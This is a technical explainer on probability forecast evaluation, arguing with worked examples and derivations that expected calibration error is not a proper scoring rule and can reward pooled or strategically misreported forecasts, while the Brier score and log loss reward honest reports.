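# Why calibration error is not a proper scoring rule, and what optimizing it rewards

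## Probability reports, scoring rules and calibration

Probability forecasts, whether of rain, disease or the correctness of a computer's answer, can be checked against outcomes in two long-established ways. One is to score each forecast with a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they actually believe. The other is to check whether events forecast at 70% happened about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Forecasts that pass this check at every level are calibrated, and calibration error measures how far they fall short. The two checks are easy to confuse because a forecaster who knows and states the true probabilities has no calibration error and also gets the best expected score available. But a forecaster can also reach zero calibration error in other ways, including some that discard most of what the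 forecaster knows.

### Reports and scoring rules

A report, written r, is the probability that a predictor states for one event. The outcome, written y, is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The predictor may be a person, a weather model or a classifier, which is a program that sorts inputs into classes. For classifiers and language models, the event is often that the predictor's own answer is correct. For example, a model may name the capital of a country and give its answer a probability of 0.8. The outcome is then 1 if the answer is correct. The base rate is ordinarily the overall frequency of the event, so in this case it is the model's overall accuracy.

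A scoring rule is a function that takes one report and its outcome and returns a number. Lower numbers are better here. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, find this convention in most of the recent literature. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in the influential older paper *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat scores as rewards to maximize, so the sign convention differs between papers.

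Suppose the event has true probability p. The expected score of a report r is the score it gets if the event happens, weighted by p, plus the score it gets if the event does not happen, weighted by 1 − p. The rule is proper if no report has a lower expected score than r = p, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher one. A forecaster rarely knows p, so she calculates her expected score from her own belief about the event. Under a strictly proper rule, she minimizes this expected score only by reporting her belief.

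The idea came from meteorology. Glenn Brier of the U.S. Weather Bureau complained that forecasters could "play" the existing verification systems, because it was often easier to work out which forecast would score well than to predict the weather. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) proposed a score meant to remove that temptation. For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score is the squared difference between report and outcome, (r − y)², averaged over reports. (Brier's original version adds the same quantity for the "no" side, so it runs from 0 to 2, twice the scale used here.) Waghmare and Ziegel credit the first clear statement of propriety in its modern form to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy, the designer of the programming language Lisp.

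Three lines of algebra show that the Brier score is strictly proper. The expected score of a report r, when the true probability is p, is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²

= p − 2pr + r²

= p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The first term, p(1 − p), measures the event's uncertainty and does not depend on the report. The second term is the squared distance between the report r and the true probability p, which is zero at r = p and positive everywhere else. Waghmare and Ziegel call the first term the entropy of the score and the second its divergence, and every proper scoring rule has a version of both.

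If p is 0.7, an honest report has an expected Brier score of 0.21, a report of 0.9 has an expected score of 0.25, and a report of 1 has an expected score of 0.30. The same arithmetic applies to an example in Brier's paper, a set of ten daily rain forecasts in which it rained three times. A forecaster who couldn't tell one day from another would do best by reporting 0.3 every day, which scores 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 on the scale used here. Reporting 0.2 every day scores 0.22, because missing 0.3 by 0.1 adds 0.1² = 0.01. The actual forecaster, who could tell the days apart to some degree, scored about 0.095.

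Some natural-looking scoring rules are improper. One example is the unsquared distance between report and outcome. With p at 0.7, an honest report has an expected distance of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, whereas a report of 1 has an expected distance of only 0.30. A forecaster scored this way does best by reporting 1 whenever p is above one half. Gneiting and Raftery prove that the corresponding rule for continuous quantities, which they call the linear score, is improper "despite its intuitive appeal".

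Some rules fall between these cases because they are proper but not strictly proper. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives the zero-one loss as the standard example. It counts an error when the report falls on the wrong side of one half, and ignores how far the report is from one half. When p is 0.7, reports of 0.51, 0.7 and 0.99 all have the same expected loss of 0.3. Reporting p minimizes the expected loss, but so does any other report on the same side of one half. A strictly proper rule is needed to elicit the probability itself rather than only a yes or no.

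### Log loss

The other strictly proper rule in everyday use is log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the outcome that occurred. If the reported probability of an event is r, the score is −ln r if the event happens and −ln(1 − r) if it does not. Machine-learning papers also call log loss negative log-likelihood or cross-entropy, and it is the usual training loss for neural networks.

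A higher report r lowers the log loss when the event occurs and raises it when the event does not. The expected log loss is −p ln r − (1 − p) ln(1 − r), and its slope in r is (r − p) / (r(1 − r)). That slope is negative below p and positive above it, so the only minimum is at r = p. For p = 0.7, the honest report has an expected log loss of 0.611, compared with 0.765 for a report of 0.9.

The two rules differ most for reports near 0 or 1. The Brier score of a single report is at most 1, while a report of 0 for an event that then happens has infinite log loss. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021) point out in *Classifier Calibration* that a few cases in which the truth received very little probability can dominate the average log loss. The two rules can therefore rank two imperfect predictors differently. Suppose the true probability is 0.1, one predictor reports 0 and another reports 0.3.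 The first has the better expected Brier score, 0.10 against 0.13, but its expected log loss is infinite. The best report under both rules is 0.1. Waghmare and Ziegel note that such differences in ranking persist even with unlimited data.

### Calibration and expected calibration error

Calibration is a property of a set of reports. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) gives the simplest case, in which ten answers each carry a confidence of 0.7 and seven are right, so the reports are perfectly calibrated. A single report of 0.7 cannot be perfectly calibrated on its own, because the outcome is either 0 or 1 and the report misses it by 0.7 or 0.3.

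Formally, a predictor is calibrated if, for every value v that it reports, the event happens with frequency v among the cases that received v. Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average departure from this. For a predictor that uses a limited number of distinct values, *Comparing Calibration Error Metrics*, a University of Washington course note, defines it over the whole population as

ECE = Σ Pr(report = v) × |frequency of the event when the report is v − v|,

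with the sum running over all the values the predictor reports. In words: take the gap at each value, ignore its sign, and weight it by how often the value comes up. If the reports vary continuously, an average over their distribution replaces the sum.

In practice nobody has the whole population, and a model may never state exactly the same probability twice. The usual remedy is to sort the reports into bins, commonly ten or so of equal width, and to treat each bin as if it were one value:

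ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |frequency in bin − mean report in bin|.

Because this is an estimate from a sample, Silva Filho and colleagues prefer to read the first E in ECE as "estimated". Their survey gives an example with 30 cases, and the event occurs in ten of them. The table below recomputes the example from the probabilities they list.

| Reports in bin | Cases | Mean report | Events | Frequency | Gap | Cases × gap |
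|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 11 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| over 0.2, to 0.4 | 7 | 0.35 | 3 | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| over 0.4, to 0.6 | 3 | 0.57 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.70 |
| over 0.6, to 0.8 | 7 | 0.77 | 2 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 3.40 |
| over 0.8, to 1 | 2 | 0.95 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

A quicker way to get each value in the last column is to take the difference between the sum of the reports in the bin and the number of events there. The seven reports in the fourth bin add up to 5.4, so the classifier in effect predicted 5.4 events, and 2 occurred. That bin contributes more than half of the column's total of 5.63. Dividing the total by 30 gives an ECE of 0.188. (Silva Filho and colleagues print 0.1873 because they round the gaps first.)

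The ECE depends on the choice of bins. If all 30 cases go into a single bin, the reports sum to 12.57 against 10 events, so the ECE is 0.086, less than half the earlier figure for the same predictions. It falls because the reports that were too low cancel part of the error in those that were too high. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) lists this cancellation among several defects of the binned measure. Some alternatives avoid hard bins, including MMCE (maximum mean calibration error), which compares pairs of cases and can be used in training.

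A reliability diagram plots the information in the table before the averaging. Each bin is a point, with its mean report on the horizontal axis and the frequency of the event on the vertical axis. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means that the reports in that bin were too high, and a point above it means they were too low. In 123 rain forecasts that Cleve Hallenbeck published in 1920, for instance, it rained on 8 of the 15 occasions with a forecast of 40 to 49%, or 53% of the time, so that point is a little above the diagonal.

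The pattern of the points matters as well as their distance from the diagonal. An overconfident predictor of a yes-or-no event gives reports that are too extreme, so its points lie above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right. Underconfidence produces the reverse. Some authors plot each point at the centre of its bin instead of at the mean report, which can make calibrated predictions look wrong by up to half a bin's width. The points also do not show how many cases each one represents, so careful versions add a histogram of the reports underneath.

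It is reasonable to measure calibration separately, even though strictly proper scoring rules already reward reporting the true probabilities. Nixon and colleagues note that, in practice, networks trained on log loss often end up miscalibrated anyway, and that a proper score does not by itself show how much of a bad result is due to miscalibration. The Brier score can be split into a calibration part and a remainder, but its total mixes the two.

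### The whole distribution or the top answer

With more than two possible answers, "calibrated" has more than one meaning. A classifier for three diseases gives each patient three probabilities. The full distribution is calibrated if, among patients who received the same three probabilities, each disease occurs at its predicted frequency. The top answer's confidence is calibrated if, among patients with the same largest probability, the first-choice diagnosis is correct with that frequency.

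The second requirement is much weaker. Suppose the classifier gives each of 100 patients probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for three diseases, which occur in 60, 10 and 30 of them. The top answer has a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated, but the probabilities for the other two diseases are badly wrong. They would mislead a doctor deciding whether to rule out the third disease. Classwise calibration is an intermediate requirement that checks the stated probabilities for each class separately.

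Nixon and colleagues trace the name ECE to a 2015 paper by Naeini and colleagues, and the now common practice of computing it only on the top answer to Guo and colleagues in 2017. Silva Filho and colleagues do not object to the top-answer version itself, but they note that later authors do not always realize how much weaker a requirement it is. The versions also give different figures on the same data. The 30 predictions in the table above come from a three-class problem, and the table treats the first class as the event. The ECE of those predictions is 0.212 when computed on the confidence of the top answer. When a language model writes a free-text answer and states one confidence in it, there is no list of classes to check, and people usually mean calibration of that single confidence.

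### Two worked examples

Suppose that half of a large set of questions have a true probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.2. For example, a language model might get nine in ten of the first kind right and one in five of the second. The base rate is 0.55. Three predictors can all tell the two groups apart, and they report as follows.

| Predictor | Report, first group | Report, second group | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
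|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.413 |
| Constant | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.2475 | 0.688 |
| Slightly too high | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.1275 | 0.427 |

These are population values, with no sampling noise or binning. The honest predictor's ECE is zero because each report equals the frequency in its group. The constant predictor always reports 0.55, and the event happens in 55% of cases, so its ECE is also zero. Gneiting and Raftery describe the equivalent in weather forecasting, a forecast taken from the historical record, as calibrated by construction. The third predictor's reports are off by 0.05 in each group.

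ECE thus ranks the honest and constant predictors joint first and the slightly high predictor last. Both strictly proper rules rank the honest predictor first, the slightly high one close behind, and the constant one far behind both.

Some effects appear only with more than two groups, so a second example has true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, with a base rate of 0.5.

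## Why calibration error does not reward the single honest report

A scoring rule gives each report its own score, and the score of a set of reports is the sum or average of those scores. *Accuracy and Calibration*, an essay published by the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, defines the accuracy of a set of probabilities this way. With ECE, a report's contribution depends on the other reports in its group and their outcomes.

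No scoring rule averages out to ECE, and a very simple predictor is enough to prove it. If one did, ECE would create the same incentives as that rule.

### No scoring rule averages to calibration error

Suppose a predictor gives the same report r to every case, and the event happens in a fraction q of them. Take any scoring rule, and write S(r, 1) for the score when the event happens and S(r, 0) for the score when it does not. The average score over the set is

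qS(r, 1) + (1 − q)S(r, 0)

= S(r, 0) + q[S(r, 1) − S(r, 0)].

With r fixed, the two scores are fixed numbers, so the average score is a straight line in q. The ECE of the same set is |q − r|, which falls to zero as q rises to r and then rises again. Because the ECE has a kink at q = r and a straight line has none, the average score cannot equal the ECE at every q.

No scoring rule S has the ECE as its average. If the event never happens (q = 0), the ECE is r, so S(r, 0) would have to be r. If it always happens (q = 1), the ECE is 1 − r, so S(r, 1) would have to be 1 − r. Only the unsquared distance between report and outcome meets both requirements. But if the report is 0.6 and the event happens in 60% of cases, the average distance is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, while the ECE is 0. Unsquared distance is also improper, as the earlier example showed. For a set with a single case, where q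 can only be 0 or 1, ECE is exactly this improper rule.

Squaring the gap does not turn it into an average of single scores either, because (q − r)² = q² − 2qr + r² is a parabola in q. But only the q² term makes it curve, and adding q(1 − q) removes that term:

(q − r)² + q(1 − q)

= q − 2qr + r²

= q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r².

The last line is the average Brier score of the set, so for a group of equal reports, the Brier score is the squared calibration error plus q(1 − q). If ten reports of 0.6 come true five times, the squared calibration error is 0.01, q(1 − q) is 0.25, and the Brier score is 0.26. When a predictor uses several different reports, the same identity holds within each group, and q(1 − q) depends on which cases the predictor gave the same report.

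The extra term is also why people want a separate calibration measure. A forecaster who reports 0.5 for every toss of a fair coin has a calibration error that shrinks towards zero as the tosses accumulate, but her average Brier score stays at 0.25. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) assesses proper scoring rules as calibration measures and finds that they are truthful, because honest reports minimize the expected penalty, but not "complete", because honest reports do not bring the average penalty down to zero. Subtracting q(1 − q) gives a number that is zero for calibrated reports, but it removes the incentive to report each probability honestly.

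### One report against a past record

A small example shows how that incentive disappears. A forecaster reported 0.6 on each of ten past days, for a predicted total of six events, but only five occurred. She knows that today the event has a true probability of 0.8.

If she honestly reports 0.8, today's report forms its own group, and the old shortfall of 1 remains. Today's report adds a gap of 0.2 if the event happens and 0.8 if it does not, which is 0.32 on average. Over 11 reports, the expected ECE is 1.32/11 = 0.120.

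If she repeats 0.6 instead, her 11 reports add up to 6.6 predicted events. With probability 0.8 the count of events rises to 6, which is 0.6 short, and with probability 0.2 it stays at 5, which is 1.6 short. The expected shortfall is 0.80, so the expected ECE is 0.80/11 = 0.073.

| Today's report | ECE if the event happens | ECE if it does not | Expected ECE | Expected Brier score of today's report |
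|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (honest) | 0.109 | 0.164 | 0.120 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 (repeated) | 0.055 | 0.145 | 0.073 | 0.20 |

Repeating 0.6 gives the forecaster a lower ECE than reporting honestly, whether or not the event happens, so she takes no risk by misreporting. Under the Brier score, misreporting would give her a worse score on average.

The misreport works because it adds 0.6 to the predicted number of events and an average of 0.8 to the actual number, which reduces the old shortfall by 0.2 on average. An honest report adds the same amount to the predicted number as to the expected actual number, so it does not change its group's expected imbalance, and the randomness of today's outcome can only widen the expected gap or leave it unchanged. Before dividing by the number of reports, a well-chosen misreport therefore lowers the expected total of the gaps, which honest reporting never does.

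The honest report of 0.8 would lose even if the forecaster already had a perfectly calibrated record at that value. Suppose the forecaster had also reported 0.8 on ten earlier days and the event had happened on eight of them. On average, reporting 0.8 today would still add 0.32 to the total gap, and repeating 0.6 would still remove 0.20.

Binning makes the incentive worse. With five equal-width bins, 0.6 falls in the bin for reports above 0.4 and up to 0.6. Any report in that bin is now grouped with the old record, and a lower report adds less to the predicted number of events. A report just above 0.4, about half the true probability, minimizes the expected ECE at about 0.055. Its expected Brier score is 0.32, twice that of the honest report.

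### Forecasting to repair the record

Honest forecasters can still be well calibrated. A coherent Bayesian is someone whose probabilities obey the rules of probability and who updates them on evidence by those same rules. In 1982 Dawid proved, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, that such a person expects to be well calibrated. In 1985 the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld, in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules*, examined whether calibration can be a good reason to judge one set of probabilistic assertions more reliable than another. Dawid's theorem gives some grounds to doubt that it can. Two coherent forecasters with very different opinions will each expect to be well calibrated, so the prospect of a calibration check gives neither a reason to adopt the other's probabilities.

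A forecaster can also be calibrated without any opinion about the event. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster who may randomize can guarantee good calibration in the long run against any sequence of outcomes, even one an adversary picks. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) gives a particularly simple procedure for yes-or-no events, in which the forecaster chooses each day's forecast to offset the calibration errors in the record so far.

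The forecaster chooses her reports from an evenly spaced grid, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. For each value she keeps a running imbalance, which is the number of events on the days she reported that value minus the number she predicted for those days. If some value has an imbalance of exactly zero, she reports it. Otherwise she looks for two neighbouring values, the lower with too many events and the higher with too few. Such a pair must exist, because a report of 0 can only have too many events and a report of 1 can only have too few. She picks one of the two at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to the size of their imbalances. For instance, if 0.4 has two events too many and 0.5 has one too few, she reports 0.5 with probability two thirds.

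Whatever happens next, today's error then tends to go in the opposite direction from past errors. With a finer grid, the procedure guarantees a smaller average calibration error. The forecaster never uses any information about tomorrow's event, so Foster and Hart conclude that "forecasting" is a misnomer and suggest "backcasting". They also argue that the good calibration plots of well-known election and sports forecasters should not surprise anyone, since calibration is so easy to achieve. They do not accuse those forecasters of hedging on purpose, and they note that such forecasters also face stronger tests, such as the Brier score.

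The procedure is for a forecaster who knows nothing about the outcomes, whereas Haghtalab and colleagues study one who knows the true probabilities and can choose whether to report them. In their main example, events come in blocks of three. The first event in each block is a fair coin toss, the second never happens, and the third always happens. An honest forecaster reports 0.5, 0 and 1. Her reports of 0 and 1 are perfect, but the coin tosses will rarely split exactly in half, so her reports of 0.5 show some calibration error.

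A strategic forecaster also reports 0.5 for the coin toss, but she waits for the result before making her other reports. If the toss came up 1, she reports 0.5 for the impossible event, and if it came up 0, she reports 0.5 for the certain event. She reports the remaining event honestly. In each block, exactly one of the two events she gave 0.5 happens, so her ECE at the end of each block is exactly zero.

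Over 100 blocks, the honest forecaster's expected ECE is about 0.013. Her average Brier score is 0.083. The strategic forecaster's is worse, at 0.167, because in every block she does not report an outcome she is certain of. ECE still ranks the strategic forecaster first.

The blocks are artificial, but Haghtalab and colleagues also prove a more general result for smooth calibration error, a relative of ECE that treats nearby reports alike. For any sequence of independent events whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, the total error of honest reports grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of reports. A forecaster who misreports can keep the total to a power of the logarithm of that number, which grows far more slowly. The misreporter's average error then goes to zero, and so does the honest forecaster's if her total grows no faster than the square root. In that case,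 the misreporter's advantage matters mainly for short records and for close comparisons between good forecasters.

A better-designed calibration measure can shrink the incentive to misreport but cannot remove it, at least when the forecaster sees each outcome before making her next report. In *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, Gokul, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove that no complete and sound measure makes honest reporting optimal in every case, even if all the events are independent. These are modest requirements. Complete here means that a calibrated predictor's expected error goes to zero as the sample grows, and sound means that a miscalibrated predictor's does not.

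For example, a forecaster might predict ten fair coin tosses and then ten events that are certain to happen. The tosses all come up 0 with probability 1 in 1,024. If they do, and she has reported 0.5 for each toss and honestly reports 1 for each certain event, her ECE is 0.25. If she instead keeps reporting 0.5, ten of her twenty reports of 0.5 are followed by an event, and her ECE is zero. Her expected ECE is therefore lower if she misreports after this history and is honest after every other than if she is always honest.

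With enough tosses, the same reasoning applies to any complete and sound measure that ignores the order of the cases. For measures that depend on order, Gokul and colleagues turn a calibrated record into a miscalibrated one, changing one case at a time. The measure must give the miscalibrated record a higher expected error, so at least one of the changes must raise the error. Undoing that change is a misreport that lowers the expected error after some history.

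But the gain this argument guarantees is tiny. For 20 reports and fair coins, it is about one five-millionth of the difference between the expected errors of the calibrated and the miscalibrated record. Gokul and colleagues also construct measures for which misreporting has almost no advantage, and truthful calibration measures exist for predictors that report on a whole batch without feedback. The theorem rules out perfect honesty as the best policy in the sequential setting, but it does not show that every calibration measure is as easy to exploit as ECE.

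### The claim that MMCE is a proper scoring rule

Some machine-learning papers nevertheless describe a calibration error as proper. In 2018, Kumar, Sarawagi and colleagues introduced MMCE, the calibration error that compares pairs of cases, in *Trainable Calibration Measures For Neural Networks From Kernel Mean Embeddings*. Their first theorem states that MMCE is zero if and only if the predictor is perfectly calibrated, and they add that this "implies that MMCE is a proper scoring rule".

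In *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) repeat the phrase for CLOvE, which adds up MMCE over several domains, such as different hospitals. They explain that they mean CLOvE is zero if and only if the classifier is perfectly calibrated in every domain.

Kumar and colleagues proved that MMCE is zero exactly when the predictor is calibrated. MMCE is based on weighted averages of the errors (outcome minus report), where the weights depend on the report. If the predictor is calibrated, the errors cancel at every report value, so every such average is zero. If it is not calibrated, the errors fail to cancel over some interval of reports, and weights concentrated on that interval give a nonzero average. MMCE is the largest average obtainable from a family of weightings rich enough to detect any such interval. Kumar and colleagues also describe MMCE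 as a "faithful" measure of calibration error, which fits what they proved.

Propriety instead concerns which report has the best expected score when the event has a given true probability, and the theorem does not address this. The theorem does, however, imply that MMCE is not strictly proper. In the two-group example, the constant predictor that always reports 0.55 is calibrated, so by the theorem its MMCE is zero, the same as the honest predictor's.

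Kumar and colleagues point out that a model can have an ECE of zero by always choosing the most common class and reporting its frequency. Wald and colleagues write that always predicting the average outcome gives a perfectly calibrated classifier. In a toy problem with two features, they also find that a constant classifier is one of those that bring CLOvE to zero.

MMCE is proper in a weak sense. With unlimited data, a predictor that reports the true probabilities has an MMCE of zero, and no predictor can do better. This makes MMCE proper but not strictly proper, like the zero-one loss. The guarantee is weak because a measure that was zero for every predictor would also satisfy it. The zero-one loss at least penalizes a report on the wrong side of one half, whereas MMCE gives the same score to an honest predictor and one that always reports the base rate.

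The weaker claim does not hold for CLOvE. Wald and colleagues describe a classifier that reports 0.9 for a set of patients, of whom 85% are ill in one hospital and 95% in another. If half of these patients come from each hospital and the classifier cannot tell which hospital a patient comes from, 0.9 is the honest report. CLOvE still penalizes it because it is wrong within each hospital. If the two hospitals have the same base rate, reporting that base rate for every patient would bring CLOvE to zero. The penalty fits CLOvE's purpose of discouraging reliance on features whose meaning changes from place to place. But a rule that ranks an honest report below the base rate is not proper even in the weak sense.

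Squared MMCE does reward the honest report when there is only one case. It is an average over pairs of cases, including each case paired with itself, of the product of the two errors, weighted by how close the two reports are. With one case, and if identical reports have weight 1, this is the squared error, which is the Brier score. But MMCE itself is the square root, which for one case is the absolute error, and that is not proper. With more cases, the total also includes products between different cases, and errors of opposite sign reduce it.

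The forecaster with ten past reports of 0.6 therefore has the same incentive under MMCE to repeat 0.6 instead of honestly reporting 0.8. With the kernel (the function that sets the weights) that Kumar and colleagues chose for their experiments, the expected MMCE is 0.094 for the honest 0.8 and 0.073 for the repeated 0.6. The expected squared MMCE is also lower for the repeated 0.6, by about 30%.

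The general impossibility result also applies to MMCE. Kumar and colleagues prove that the MMCE of a sample converges to its population value. This convergence and their first theorem together make the measure both complete and sound in the sense of Gokul and colleagues. The word "proper" matters little for the experiments in either paper, since both add their calibration term to an ordinary training loss. But a reader who took it literally could wrongly conclude that a model trained on MMCE alone would learn to report the true probabilities.

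## What one confidence for every question gains and loses

In the two-group example, always reporting 0.55 gives the same ECE as honest reporting but about twice the Brier score (0.2475 against 0.125). The entire difference comes from a part of the Brier score that calibration error leaves out.

### Splitting the Brier score

Group the cases by report. Suppose a fraction w of all cases gets the report r, and the event happens in a fraction q of them. The average Brier score within that group is (q − r)² + q(1 − q), by the identity from the previous section. Averaging over the groups gives

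Brier score = Σ w(q − r)² + Σ w q(1 − q).

The first sum, the calibration term, is the ECE with each gap squared, so it is zero exactly when the ECE is zero. The second sum depends only on which cases the predictor grouped together, not on the reports, and it is small when the event is very common or very rare within each group. Statisticians call it refinement. *The Comparison and Evaluation of Forecasters* (DeGroot and Fienberg, 1982) is one of the works usually credited with this two-part form.

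Refinement still mixes the difficulty of the questions with the predictor's ability to sort them. Writing b for the base rate, which is the weighted average of the q's, separates the two:

Σ w q(1 − q)

= b − Σ w q²

= b(1 − b) − Σ w(q − b)².

The full split is therefore

Brier score = Σ w(q − r)² − Σ w(q − b)² + b(1 − b),

or calibration term minus resolution plus uncertainty. Allan Murphy published this three-part version in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). Meteorologists still use his name for the calibration term, "reliability", which is confusing because a lower value is better.

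Siegert (2016), in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, obtains the terms as differences between average Brier scores, which makes them easier to interpret. If the predictor replaced each report with the event's actual frequency in that group, its Brier score would fall by the calibration term. If it then replaced those frequencies with the base rate, its score would rise by the resolution. Its score would then equal the uncertainty, which is the score of a predictor that always reports the base rate.

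The split is exact when every case in a group has the same report. If a group is a bin of different reports, the Brier score has extra terms for the variation within the bin.

For the three predictors in the two-group example, the terms are as follows.

| Predictor | Calibration term | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | 0.1225 | 0.2475 | 0.125 | 0 |
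| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0.2475 | 0.2475 | 0 |
| Slightly too high | 0.0025 | 0.1225 | 0.2475 | 0.1275 | 0.05 |

The uncertainty is 0.55 × 0.45 for all three predictors because they face the same questions. The honest and slightly high predictors both separate the groups, whose frequencies are each 0.35 from the base rate, so their resolution is 0.35² = 0.1225. The constant predictor has zero resolution. This lost resolution adds 49 times as much to the Brier score as the slightly high predictor's error of 0.05, but the ECE measures only that error.

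A resolution of zero is not always a fault. If a forecaster can't tell the two groups apart, 0.55 is her honest report for every question, and 0.2475 is the best expected Brier score she can get. The constant predictor here could tell the groups apart but gives both the same report, which is called pooling. Its ECE is zero whether or not it can tell them apart.

A predictor can also pool its cases into several groups instead of one. In the even-spread example, where true probabilities run evenly from 0 to 1, honest reports have a resolution of 1/12 and a Brier score of 0.167. Reporting 0.25 for every case below one half and 0.75 for every case above it lowers the resolution to 1/16 and raises the Brier score to 0.188. Always reporting 0.5 raises the Brier score to 0.25. All three strategies have an ECE of zero.

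Resolution alone would be no better as a target, because it ignores the values reported. A predictor that swapped its reports for the two groups, giving 0.2 for the first and 0.9 for the second, would keep the full resolution of 0.1225. Its calibration term would be 0.49 and its Brier score 0.615, far worse than the constant predictor's. The Brier score rewards honest reporting because it combines calibration and resolution.

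In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart use the two-part form to argue that forecasters should be judged by their Brier score, since a forecaster can always make her calibration score arbitrarily small. They treat refinement as the evidence of expertise, and show that a forecaster can become calibrated without losing that expertise. In the two-group example, she would change her reports of 0.95 and 0.25 to 0.9 and 0.2, which removes the calibration term and keeps the groups separate.

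### The same split for log loss

Jochen Bröcker showed in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) that every proper scoring rule has a split of this kind. Within a group, the average score is the entropy at q plus the divergence between r and q, and the divergence is the group's calibration term. Reporting the base rate b in every group would give an overall average score equal to the entropy at b, which is the uncertainty. The resolution is the uncertainty minus the average entropy within the groups.

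For log loss in the two-group example, the uncertainty is 0.688 and the resolution of any predictor that separates the groups is 0.275. The honest predictor's log loss is 0.688 − 0.275 = 0.413. The constant predictor has no resolution, so its log loss is 0.688. The slightly high predictor has a calibration term of 0.014, so its log loss is 0.427. Pooling increases log loss by about 20 times as much as the small miscalibration does, compared with 49 times for the Brier score.

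*Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2024) proves two further results for a family of scores that includes both of these. One is that merging groups never increases resolution. It follows that the constant predictor at the base rate is the worst and least informative of all fully calibrated predictors, even though its ECE is zero, the best possible value.

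They also show that, among versions of ECE that average a whole-number power of the gap, only the squared version is the calibration term of a score in this family. Adding a resolution term and an uncertainty term to the usual unsquared ECE would therefore not produce one of these scores.

### Why pooling never raises calibration error

Pooling, which replaces all of a predictor's reports with their average, does not raise the population ECE of a calibrated predictor. It also never raises the ECE on any sample, even if the predictor is miscalibrated.

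The proof uses the shortcut from the 30-case table, in which a group's contribution is the difference between the sum of its reports and its number of events. For n cases,

n × ECE = Σ over groups |sum of reports − number of events|.

By the triangle inequality, a sum of absolute values is at least as large as the absolute value of the sum. So

n × ECE ≥ |sum of all reports − total number of events|.

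If every case instead gets the average report, there is only one group, the sum of the reports is unchanged, and the right-hand side equals n times the new ECE. The argument requires no assumption about the true probabilities, and it also works for bins.

In the 30-case example, the five-bin ECE was 0.188. The reports averaged 0.419, and the event occurred in a third of the cases. If the classifier had reported 0.419 for all 30 cases, its ECE would have been 0.086, the same as in the earlier calculation that merged the five bins into one.

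Pooling leaves the ECE unchanged if every group errs in the same direction. For example, both of the slightly high predictor's reports are 0.05 too high. Its average report is 0.60 and the base rate is 0.55, so its ECE stays at 0.05 after pooling, while its Brier score rises from 0.1275 to 0.25. To lower its ECE, it would also have to move the common report toward the base rate.

*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) extends the inequality to a broad set of measures. It holds for smooth calibration error, ECE, binned ECE, and the distance to calibration, which is roughly the smallest average change that would make the reports calibrated. For the last three, it also holds when each gap or change is raised to any power of at least 1. The inequality holds for all of these measures because the gap between the average report and the event's frequency sets a minimum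 for each one, and a constant predictor's error equals that minimum. For example, calibrated reports must average to the event's frequency, so making reports calibrated requires an average change of at least that gap.

The inequality is often strict. Hartline and colleagues note that all of these measures are positive if the reports are distinct values between, say, one third and two thirds (for binned ECE, the reports must also fall in more than one bin). If the outcomes happen to average to the mean report, the constant predictor's error is zero. Sampling noise can therefore give the constant predictor a lower error than an honest predictor, even though the two would tie in the population.

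MMCE is not on their list, and the inequality can fail for it. With the kernel from the earlier MMCE example, pooling raises the slightly high predictor's MMCE from 0.038 to 0.050. MMCE gives less weight to pairs of errors whose reports are far apart, and pooling brings the reports together.

### Hedging halfway

Calibration error does not always reward caution. For example, a classifier with K possible answers might hedge by giving each a probability of 1/K. This is calibrated over the full distribution only if all the classes are equally frequent. For the three diseases in the earlier example, which occur in 60%, 10% and 30% of patients, reporting one third for each is wrong by 0.27, 0.23 and 0.03.

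Calibration measured on the top answer alone depends on how the classifier breaks the three-way tie. If it always names the first disease, it is right 60% of the time but its confidence is 33%. If it chooses at random, it is right a third of the time regardless of how common each disease is, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated.

Partial hedging is not calibrated either. Suppose a predictor in the two-group example moves both honest reports a fraction s of the way to 0.55, so they become 0.9 − 0.35s and 0.2 + 0.35s. As long as the reports differ, each is 0.35s from its group's true probability, so the ECE is 0.35s. The table gives this exact value, the ECE with ten equal-width bins, and the Brier score.

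| Fraction s | Reports | ECE, exact | ECE, ten bins | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 and 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 and 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.130 |
| 0.5 | 0.725 and 0.375 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.156 |
| 0.8 | 0.62 and 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.203 |
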